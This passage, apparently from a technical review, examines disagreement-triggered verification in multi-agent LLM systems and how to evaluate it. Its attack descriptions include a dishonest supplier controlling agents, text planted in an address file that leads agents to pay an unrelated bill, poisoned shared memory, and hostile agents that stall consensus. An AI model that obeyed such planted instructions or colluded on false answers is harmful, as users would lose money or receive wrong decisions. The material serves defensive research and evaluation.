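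Thirty-three people, mostly students or graduates in technical subjects, compared the gate's reports with the ordinary summaries without knowing which was which. Two thirds found the ordinary summaries more fluent. For a debate that ended in deadlock, 75.8% considered the gate's divergence report more faithful to the evidence than the ordinary summary, which invented a compromise. The average trust rating was 3.27 out of 5 for the divergence report and 2.45 for the invented compromise. For a less divided debate about allocating energy, trust in the two versions was similar.

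The gate checks a summary against the debate record, not the outside world. If a false sensor reading enters the record and every agent accepts it, the gate will count a summary that repeats the reading as fully supported.

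## Manipulated agents and planted evidence

An attacker can cause errors deliberately, by taking control of some of the agents or by planting false evidence for them to find. Suppose a dishonest supplier wants the furniture company to pay €1,032.50 for the order that costs €1,002.50. How well a disagreement trigger protects the company depends on what the supplier controls:

| The supplier controls | Does the verifier run? | Result |
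|---|---|---|
| Some of the agents | Yes, if an honest agent gives a different total | The right total if the check is sound, plus the cost of the check |
| All the agents | No, because their totals match | The company overpays |
| The file that the agents read | No, if they all read the same false price | The company overpays |
| A file that only the verifier reads | Only if the agents disagree | The verifier reads the false price correctly and rejects the right total |
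| The verifier | Only if the agents disagree | The verifier returns whatever total the supplier wants |

A majority vote fails once most of the agents are hostile. If any disagreement triggers an external check, one honest agent is enough to guarantee the check, but not a right answer. Refereed delegation also needs only one honest agent, but does guarantee a right answer. Triggering the check only above a threshold of dissenting votes gives weaker protection, because a large enough hostile majority can prevent the check.

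### The cost of false disagreement

A hostile agent that cannot change the answer can still waste money by triggering unnecessary checks. If honest agents would disagree over 15 invoices in 100, one agent that always gives a false total can raise the number of checks from 15 to nearly 100. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar risk, in which false reports of discrepancies make a team of agents keep replanning until they exhaust their shared resources.

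Experiments suggest that hostile agents can easily stall a group. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had eight honest agents try to agree on a number that one of them had proposed at the start, then added one to four agents told to prevent agreement. The groups rarely settled on an invalid number, but they often ran out of time. The hostile agents were trying to cause delay, so this result is weak evidence about an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer.

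Warning the agents also reduced agreement. In groups with no hostile agents, the larger of the two models tested reached a valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention hostile agents and 59.1% when it said there might be some. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) restores agreement in a similar game with filters from older research on distributed computing, but agreement doesn't make an answer correct.

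A limit on checks can help an attacker. If the system returns to a majority vote once the limit is reached, the attacker can use up the checks on false disputes and then give the false answer they want accepted. Marking later disputes as unresolved is safer.

The system can also record how often the checks support each agent. In the earlier example of two agents with 80% accuracy, each was right in 8 of their 21 disputes. If the verifier is accurate and the disputes are independent, an honest agent with that success rate would lose ten disputes in a row less than 1% of the time, while an agent that always lies would lose all ten. This record would not expose an agent that lies only occasionally, but it is harder to fake than stated confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that systems that favour confident agents assume that hostile agents report their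 confidence honestly.

### One hostile agent in a debate

A false answer does more damage if the honest agents read it before anyone checks it. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured this in debates among three agents. They started with three copies of one model, then replaced one with a different model that was either honest or instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The agents answered separately, then revised their answers over four more rounds.

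The table shows the final accuracy of the honest agents that ran the original model. MATH-hard contains difficult competition problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics.

| Original model and problems | Three copies | With an honest newcomer | With a hostile newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH-hard | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

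The hostile newcomer halved the larger Llama model's accuracy but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the quality of the hostile agent's argument made no consistent difference.

Whether to add a different model depends on how likely it is to be hostile. If an honest newcomer brings a gain *b* and a hostile one a loss *c*, adding it helps on average as long as the probability that it is hostile is below

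*q* = *b* / (*b* + *c*).

Nilayam and colleagues put this break-even probability at 98%, 88% and 77% for the three rows of the table. However, they measured gains and losses by the share of changed answers that ended up wrong. That share was already 89% among three copies of the larger Llama model, so adding a hostile model could hardly raise it. The final accuracies in the table give break-even probabilities of 59%, 96% and 34% instead. The case for adding an unknown model is much weaker for the two Llama models than the published figures suggest.

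The researchers also tested diversity as a defence when one of the three copies was already hostile. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on problems that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first. SciBench contains university-level science problems.

| Original model and problems | No hostile agent | One hostile copy | One hostile copy and one honest different model |
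|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH-hard | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Replacing an honest copy with a different honest model, gpt-oss-120b, reduced the losses in every case, but diversity may not be the whole reason. Because of the replacement, the last column partly measures how well gpt-oss-120b keeps its own right answers. It also seems to be much better at mathematics than the Llama model. A test with a different model that is as accurate as the Llama model would separate the effects of diversity and skill.

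These debates had no external check. If disagreement among the first answers had triggered one, it could have started before the hostile agent persuaded anyone. The study covers only one hostile agent at a time and only problems with definite answers, which are the easiest conditions for such a check.

### Several agents with the same false answer

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger numbers of hostile agents. Five agents answered 100 questions and read one another's answers once. An orchestrator agent then read their responses and the evidence they reported, and gave the final answer.

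With GPT-4o in every role, three hostile agents that backed the same false answer made the system wrong on 28.3% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly. When the three chose their false answers separately, the figure was 11.3%. A majority vote would have returned the shared false answer every time, so weighing the evidence gave considerable protection. With stronger models, the error rate for a shared false answer was lower, at 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The samples were small, with 28.3% representing about 15 of 53 questions and 3.3% about 2 of 61.

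At most 3.3% of honest agents that were right at first switched to a wrong answer. But hostile agents can also win by making honest agents unsure. When the question was which film ranked first in a box-office table, both honest agents correctly answered *Avatar*. After reading three claims for *Avengers: Endgame*, one called the evidence inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. The orchestrator then chose the majority answer. The first answers clearly conflicted, and a verifier could have settled the question by reading the table.

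In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) tested an AI "doctor" on 50 questions about medication while four hostile assistants all recommended the same wrong treatment. The doctor gave a wrong prescription in 98% or 100% of cases, depending on its instructions. It gave no wrong prescriptions when a verifier compared each one with a trusted reference.

The perfect result was almost guaranteed, because the verifier had access to the same reference answers that the researchers used for scoring. The failure rate without the verifier is also hard to interpret, because any difference from the reference counted as an error, even a different dose, and the study doesn't report how often the doctor was wrong without hostile assistants. The study does show how a verifier can overrule a unanimous group if the attacker can't reach its source. But this verifier checked every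 prescription, and one triggered only by disagreement would never have run because the assistants all agreed.

The component that makes the final decision needs the most protection. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who controlled the orchestrator, the system gave a wrong answer to every question it had previously answered correctly.

### Planted evidence

False evidence can mislead honest agents too. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three members of a debating team. When only one agent had the passage, it disagreed with a given teammate in 50% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and task. For agents without the passage, the range was 7% to 39%. A disagreement trigger would therefore often fire when false evidence misleads only one agent.

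Debate did not reliably substitute for a check. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among agents that had the same passages but didn't talk. With two or three misinformed agents, it was up to 24 percentage points more accurate than that vote, though not for every model and task.

A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when the team decided by vote, and caused no significant loss when the passage was true. Berdoz and colleagues found that doubting a teammate made agreement harder, but doubting a document may be less disruptive.

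Planted text can also lead agents to take harmful actions. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a user asked only for an address update, but text planted in the address file directed the agents to an unrelated bill. Two of the five agents initially recommended paying it. After one round of discussion, all five recommended payment, and the orchestrator paid the bill. A single agent given the same task read the bill but only updated the address.

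A verifier called at the first disagreement should check the user's original message, which the attacker could not change, to see whether the user asked for a payment to be made. Rereading the bill would only confirm that it contains a request for payment.

### Showing agents the conflict

A system sometimes hides conflicting evidence from its agents. Many agents share a memory, a store of facts from earlier conversations and documents. If two stored facts conflict, the memory often returns only one, such as the more recent. An attacker who can add a fact with a later date can then decide what the agents read.

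Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, compared two versions of a system called DebateGraph. Its memory might hold, for example, an old record that a supplier is based in Lyon and a newer, false one that it is based in Oslo. One version shows the debaters only the record it ranks highest. The other shows them both records, along with each one's author, trust score and amount of supporting evidence, and whether a later record has replaced it. The three debaters then discuss the question twice, and a judge gives the final answer.

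The researchers planted a false fact for each of 122 questions:

| | Only the chosen fact | All conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the planted fact | 22 of 122 | 7 of 122 |
| Overlap with the right answer (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Tokens per question | 11,318 | 11,550 |

Showing the conflict prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks and used 2% more tokens. It also helped with questions where the attack would have failed anyway. The overlap score rose by 0.34, but turning all 15 prevented attacks into perfect answers would have added only 0.12. The rest of the gain probably came from right answers that the other version had hidden.

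The agents can benefit only if the system retrieves both sides of the conflict. Khan and colleagues first limited the search to 40 candidate facts per question, and it found the planted contradiction for only 12 of 51 attacked questions. Successful attacks fell from 5 to 3, which could easily be chance. After discovering this problem, they raised the limit to 200, which produced the results in the table. They used only one model, so the size of the effect in other systems is uncertain.

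DebateGraph also had a filter meant to keep false claims out of memory. It scored each new claim partly on groundedness, meaning whether the memory already contained the people, places or things the claim mentioned. If the memory has records about Oslo but none about Ghent, the false claim that the supplier is in Oslo will score higher on groundedness than the true claim that it has moved to Ghent.

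The filter failed because the memory already contained the answers in all of the planted facts but only 53% of the right answers. The original filter rejected none of the 122 planted facts, and a repaired version rejected 3. Turning the filter on lowered the overlap score by 0.075 and raised the number of successful attacks from 7 to 9. Besides screening new facts, the filter marked old ones as replaced, which discarded some true facts.

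A new fact that fits what is already in memory may still be false. Khan and colleagues suggest comparing it with the fact it would replace and looking for independent support. A verifier could look for that support in a source that the attacker can't edit, such as the supplier's entry in a company register.

### Correcting messages sentence by sentence

Another defence is to correct false claims as agents exchange them. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, describe a system called STAR. After each round of discussion, a model labels every sentence in an agent's message as true or false and gives its confidence. For each false sentence, it also writes a correction. The agent's suspicion score is

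*Ω* = the sum of the confidence scores of its false sentences.

If the score exceeds 0.3, the system adds the corrections to the message before other agents read it and excludes the agent from the final vote. One false sentence with a confidence of 0.4 is therefore enough to trigger both measures.

The researchers tested teams of five, two of them hostile, on general knowledge, common-sense and logic questions. These are the averages over three models and two kinds of attack:

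| Defence | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| Excluding suspicious agents from the vote | 45.0% |
| Correcting their messages | 63.8% |
| Both | 69.8% |

Corrections helped more than exclusion, probably because they stopped false claims from persuading the honest agents, who formed the majority. The full system used about twice as many tokens as an undefended debate.

The model that checks the sentences has no outside tools. It sees the question, so some of the improvement may come from the model in effect supplying the answer. If it shares a false belief with the agents, it will approve sentences that state that belief and may "correct" true ones. STAR identified more than 70% of the hostile agents in every setting, but this figure does not measure how often it wrongly accused honest ones. Excluding an honest agent would be especially harmful in a system where disagreement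 triggers verification, because that agent could be the only dissenter.

A safer combination would use STAR to find doubtful sentences and a verifier with tools to test them. Because STAR examines every message, it could also flag a claim that all the agents agree on, if its model detects that the claim is false.

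## How to test whether the trigger is worth having

To test a disagreement trigger, researchers have to compare it with other ways of spending the same money, using the same questions and verifier.

### Four policies

A system can check nothing, everything, only disputed answers, or disputed answers plus a random sample of agreed ones. The earlier example of two agents shows how these policies compare. Out of 100 questions, the agents are both right on 72, give the same wrong answer on 7, and disagree on 21. The verifier is right on 70% of the disputes.

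Suppose the verifier also corrects half of the shared errors it examines and replaces 2% of the right answers with wrong ones. If the verifier does not check a dispute, the system picks one of the two answers at random.

| Policy | Checks per 100 questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 80.0% |
| Check disputes | 21 | 86.7% |
| Check disputes and 20 random agreed answers | 41 | 87.2% |
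| Check everything | 100 | 88.8% |

Checking everything gives the highest accuracy, but most of the gain comes from checking the 21 disputes. Checking a hundred disputed answers would add about 32 right answers, while checking a hundred agreed answers would add fewer than three.

The policies in the table have different costs, so a fair test would give each the same budget. Suppose an agent's answer costs €1 and a check costs €5. Two agents and 21 checks cost €305 per 100 questions. For about the same money, a system that checks nothing could add a third agent and take a majority vote. A system that checks everything doesn't need a second agent to find disputes, so it could use one agent and a simpler check that costs €2. Checking a random sample of five agreed answers would mean checking five fewer disputes, which would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points.

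In this example, a check must cost more than about €1.27 for the trigger to be cheaper than checking every answer from one agent.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares coding agents with and without triggered checks, although its trigger is not disagreement. The success rate was 68.5% with no verification and 73.3% for a version that checked about 5% of the agent's steps, with error margins of about three points each. The checks raised the total cost by 29%, so a fairer comparison would let the unchecked agent spend 29% more too, perhaps on second attempts. Another version checked only 3.4% of steps and solved more problems, at a lower cost, than methods that checked every step.

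### When to check agreed answers

Checking agreed answers raises accuracy only if the verifier corrects more shared errors than it spoils right answers. As before, *a* and *s* are the shares of questions on which the agents agree and are right or agree and are wrong. If the verifier corrects a share *c* of the shared errors and spoils a share *h* of the right answers, checking every agreed answer changes accuracy by

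*cs* − *ha*.

The break-even spoiling rate is therefore *h* = *cs*/*a*. If the agents share an error on 7% of questions, the verifier corrects half of those errors, and the agents agree on the right answer to 72% of questions, the break-even rate is 0.5 × 7% / 72%, or about 4.9%. A verifier that spoiled 10% of those right answers would correct 3.5 answers per 100 questions and spoil 7.2. Checking everything would then give 83.0% accuracy, which is worse than checking only the disputes.

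The limit gets stricter as agents improve. If they agreed on the right answer to 90% of questions and on a wrong answer to 2%, the break-even rate would be only 1.1%.

In *Learning to Adjudicate* (2026), three agents judged whether a phone case advertised for the Realme GT7 matched an online shopping search for "realme gt7 pro case". All three called it strongly relevant, one because it overlooked the word "Pro" and the others because they assumed the case would fit both phones. The verifier compared the search with the product title and correctly labelled the pair a mismatch. But a verifier this strict could also reject an accessory that does fit both models.

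Checking a random sample instead of every agreed answer reduces the gain or loss in proportion, so it can't make a harmful check useful. Sampling is mainly useful for measuring how often the agents share an error. In the example, 7 of the 79 agreed answers (8.9%) are wrong. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain about nine errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 16%. A sample of 400 would narrow it to about 7% to 12%. A person or a more reliable method should judge the sample, because a verifier that misses half of the shared errors would also underestimate their rate by half.

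Random checks can also deter cheating, since a dishonest party can't avoid them by making all the agents agree. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, model a trader who gains *V* from getting a bad proposal approved and loses *L* if an audit detects it. If honest and dishonest reports cost the same to write, cheating doesn't pay when the chance of detection is at least

*V* / (*V* + *L*).

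Suppose the dishonest supplier from the previous section controls both agents and overcharges by €30. If the company checks a quarter of agreed invoices and catches half of the false ones it checks, it has a 12.5% chance of detecting the overcharge. The penalty would have to be at least €210 to remove the incentive to overcharge.

### Could the result change the action?

Some corrections make no practical difference. For example, a misread chair price may not matter if the company only wants to know whether an order needs a manager's approval.

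*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents that rely on stored facts. A check is worth running only if its result could change the action and the expected gain outweighs the resources it uses. Its example is a customer's address stored two months ago. An agent could reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

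Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong. A check costs €2 and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the address is correct. Holding the parcel back costs €20 in delays. The chance that the address is wrong falls to 1.2% if the check confirms the address and rises to 50% if it doesn't.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Without a check | If the check confirms the address | If the check rejects the address | Value of the check |
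|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | Send | Send | Send | €0 |
| €500 | Hold | Send | Hold | €11.40 |
| €5,000 | Hold | Hold | Hold | €0 |

For the €500 parcel, sending it unchecked has an expected loss of €50, so it is better to hold it and lose €20. With a check, there is an 82% chance of a confirmation, after which sending the parcel has an expected loss of €6.10. Otherwise the agent holds it. The average loss is

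0.82 × €6.10 + 0.18 × €20 = €8.60,

which is €11.40 less than without the check. After subtracting the €2 cost, the net gain is €9.40.

Even after a confirmation, the €5,000 parcel has an expected loss of €61, so the agent should hold it without paying for this check. A more reliable check could be worthwhile.

The check removes the same amount of uncertainty about each of the three parcels but has value for only one. Expected information gain, the measure introduced earlier for choosing between checks, would not reflect this difference. The disagreement resolver that Zhang and colleagues describe accounts for it informally, by stopping when it judges that more checks are unlikely to change the outcome.

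Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their rule in two simulated environments where some of the agents' stored facts were out of date. The table shows how often the system let a harmful action through and how often the agent completed its task.

| Policy | ToolSandbox: harmful actions | ToolSandbox: tasks completed | AppWorld: harmful actions | AppWorld: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 68.2% | 19.0% | 35.5% |
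| Check everything | 23.7% | 74.6% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Check by expected value | 0% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

Checking only when the expected value justified it cost 38% less than checking everything in ToolSandbox and 63% less in AppWorld. Some of its safety came from approving fewer actions. It approved an action in 44% of the ToolSandbox cases, compared with 63% when the system checked everything.

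In AppWorld, checking everything reduced harm the most but also reduced the completion rate by more than two thirds. Much of that drop probably occurred because the system initially carried out only 55% of the safe actions the agent proposed. Holding back safe actions is the same problem as changing right answers to wrong ones.

### The same number of checks, placed at random

A system with a trigger may do better than one without checks because checks help wherever they are placed. The control that isolates the trigger's effect uses the same verifier and the same number of checks but chooses the questions at random. In the two-agent example, checking the 21 disputed questions would give an accuracy of 86.7%, almost five percentage points higher than the 81.8% from 21 random checks.

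*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when this advantage disappears. In the model, nine simulated agents vote yes or no. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. But in 10% of cases, a shared problem, such as a misleading source, makes each agent much more likely to be wrong. After the vote, a verifier that errs 2% of the time checks about a quarter of the cases.

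The table gives the share of final answers that are wrong. A close vote is a split of 5 to 4 or 6 to 3.

| Agents' error rate in a shared failure | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

When shared failures are severe, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, and the best policy checks unanimous votes first. If each agent is wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, all nine are wrong in 39% of those failures, so 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, compared with 10% when the failures are milder.

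The verifier must also be able to avoid the agents' mistake. If it is always wrong during the milder shared failures, perhaps because it reads the same source as the agents, checking every case produces an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking nothing.

These are exact results for simulated votes, so they show what is possible, not how often it happens. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend using trusted answers to measure how often the majority and the verifier are wrong at each level of agreement. A designer can then test whether those estimates lead to better checks on new questions.

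Researchers can run the control by checking every question in a test set once and saving the results. They can then calculate every policy's accuracy from these records, including the average over many random selections.

This would miss part of the trigger's value, because a disagreement also shows the verifier what to look for. To measure that benefit, the researchers could check each disputed question twice, once with the competing answers and once with only the question and a single answer.

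### Do cheap signals find the right questions?

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested whether disagreement identifies the questions on which debate helps. They used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Each question went through three methods, and each method could generate up to 960 tokens:

- one direct answer
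- a majority vote over three answers
- a debate between two agents, followed by a moderator's verdict.

No method was best for every model and dataset. On 300 MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts, debate was best for Llama (43.7%, against 40.3% for the vote) and the vote was best for Ministral (49.0%, against 47.0% for debate). On grade-school mathematics, Llama's accuracy was 83.3% with the vote but 60.7% with debate.

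The researchers then grouped the MuSiQue questions by how much the three answers in the vote differed. These are the results for Llama:

| The three answers | Questions | Errors that debate corrected | Right answers that debate spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 | +14 |

Debate corrected errors in every group, but it rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one when all three answers differed. This is partly because the vote was right on only 16% of those questions, so there were few right answers to lose. Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe, but not where it is useful. Of the 47 questions that debate corrected, 31 had at least two matching answers. All three answers matched on only 17 of those 31, although the paper's abstract describes them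 all as unanimous.

Holding a debate only when all three answers differed gave 45.0% accuracy with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method. Neither gain was statistically significant, and neither was the combined result. Choosing correctly between the vote and the debate every time would have produced gains of 12.3 and 9.0 points.

The debate cost more than the vote, even though both had the same token limit. For Llama, the median vote generated 26 tokens and the median debate 518. The debate also made seven model calls instead of three, and each call included about 2,000 tokens of background text. At 10,000 questions a day, the vote would cost $13 and the debate $32. Hu and colleagues estimate $16 for debating only the three-way splits, but this assumes 3.6 calls per question. Voting on every question takes three calls, and debating a quarter of the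 questions adds seven calls for each of those. The average is then about 4.7 calls per question, which brings the cost to roughly $21.

The researchers also looked for a signal that would work when the answers agreed. They asked Llama to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, then to keep or change that answer. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the prompt may have caused this, but a check that changes every answer cannot help choose which ones to debate.

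These results show how much a disagreement trigger could miss when the agents are weak, but not where a verifier with tools would help, because debate brings in no outside evidence. Llama's unanimous answers were wrong on 61 of 127 questions. A verifier that corrected half of those errors could spoil up to 46% of the right answers before it did more harm than good. The case for checking agreed answers is much stronger here than in the two-agent example, where the limit was 4.9%.

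### What to report

An overall accuracy score can't show whether a trigger worked. An evaluation should also report:

| Measure | Reason to report it |
|---|---|
| How often the trigger fires | It limits how many answers the checks can change. |
| Accuracy on disputed and agreed questions separately | Many easy agreements can hide a poor verifier. |
| Right answers overturned | A count of corrections alone overstates the benefit. |
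| Shared errors missed | These are the errors that remain even with a perfect verifier. |
| Total cost | The extra agents, failed attempts and retries also cost money. |

The trigger rate alone can limit the possible benefit. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), three copies of Gemini 3 Pro determined how real events had turned out. They disagreed on 131 of 1,499 questions (8.7%), and a tie-breaking model, Claude Opus 4.5, overruled the majority in 26% of those cases. The tie-breaker therefore changed only about 34 answers. Even if every change was right, accuracy would have risen by only 2.3 percentage points over the majority vote.

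Counting only corrections can make a system look much better than it is. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a judge that compares agents' reasoning at the points where it diverges. On mathematics questions where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time on one benchmark and 82% on another, while a majority vote scores zero by definition.

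If there were only two answers to choose from, a rule that always rejected the majority would score 100% on these questions, but it would get every question wrong where the majority was right. The overall results are more informative because they include the cases where AgentAuditor replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one. In one comparison on grade-school mathematics, AgentAuditor scored 87.4% and a majority vote scored 83.5%.

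### Filtered questions, small samples and weak baselines

Researchers sometimes test only disputes in which exactly one agent is right, as Jiang and colleagues did. This filter suits a study of how experts resolve a dispute, but it removes the cases in which both agents are wrong.

In the two-agent example, one agent is right in 16 of the 21 disputes and neither is right in the other 5. A verifier that could only choose between the two answers, and chose correctly 90% of the time when one was right, would score 90% on a test filtered to those 16 disputes but 69% on all 21. The filtered test would also leave out the seven shared errors and would not measure how often the trigger fires.

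Small samples make it hard to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Jeong and colleagues tested Tool-MAD on 200 claims from the FEVER benchmark. It scored 73.0% and its closest rival among the debate methods scored 72.0%, a difference of two claims. The 95% confidence interval for Tool-MAD's score ran from 67% to 79%.

Results are even less certain for the disputed questions alone. If agents disagree on 21% of 200 questions, there are only 42 disputes, and a verifier that gets 70% of those right has a confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. If two systems answer different questions, reliably detecting an improvement from 68% to 71% takes roughly 3,700 questions per system. Fewer are usually needed if both systems answer the same questions and the comparison counts only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

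A weak baseline can make almost any method look useful. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, criticised debate research for relying on such comparisons and for testing methods on different questions. They ran five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, allowing each about six model calls per question. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

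| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3% |
| Five debate methods | 67.9% to 80.4% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 80.7% |
| Majority vote over several such answers | 82.1% |

Every debate method beat the direct answer, but none beat a single model that reasoned step by step. No debate method was significantly better than step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Using different models in the same debate improved the results.

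A test of a disagreement trigger should compare it with this kind of majority vote, given the same total budget, and with a single agent that has the verifier's tools. Otherwise the test may only show that more computation or access to a search engine helps.

### Leaked answers and wrong answer keys

A verifier with a search engine may find the test's answers online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in tests of medical and scientific knowledge. They distinguished three kinds: search results that point to the test, pages that contain the question or its source text, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

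Only the last kind consistently helped. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 87% of the full set. On another medical exam, the agent had the right answer in 3 of 39 cases just before it found a leaked answer and in 35 of 39 just after. Cases in which it had not yet answered count as wrong.

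Finding a leaked answer doesn't always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 medical questions, but its accuracy was 99% with web search and 97% without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

Leaked test answers are a particular problem if only the verifier can search the web, because they make its checks look more accurate than they would be on new questions and so exaggerate the benefit of checking. Testers can prevent this by limiting the verifier to a fixed collection of documents that excludes the test, or by using private or newly written questions. They should also save the search history so that others can look for leaks.

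The official answers may also be wrong or incomplete. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certified 105 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. Nine of them conflicted with the answer key. The system's accuracy on the certified answers was 91.4% if the key was always right, and 100% if the system was right in all nine conflicts. A panel of four AI judges reviewed the conflicts and could not settle at least two of them because the questions were ambiguous.

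*AutoVerifier* (2026) manually sorts 80 such conflicts, in which its verifier disagreed with a benchmark's label, into four categories: a real verifier error, an ambiguous reference answer, several valid answers, or a probable mistake in the label. The paper leaves the benchmark scores unchanged afterwards, so its own system gets no credit for reinterpreting questions it appeared to get wrong.

Reviewing only the answers that conflict with the key biases the results, because corrections to the key can only raise the verifier's score. Some answers that match the key may also be wrong. In the *MathDuels* mathematics contest, a wrong reference answer similarly stays in place if every solver matches it. Researchers should therefore also review a random sample of the matching answers, for the same reason that a system should sample the answers its agents agree on.
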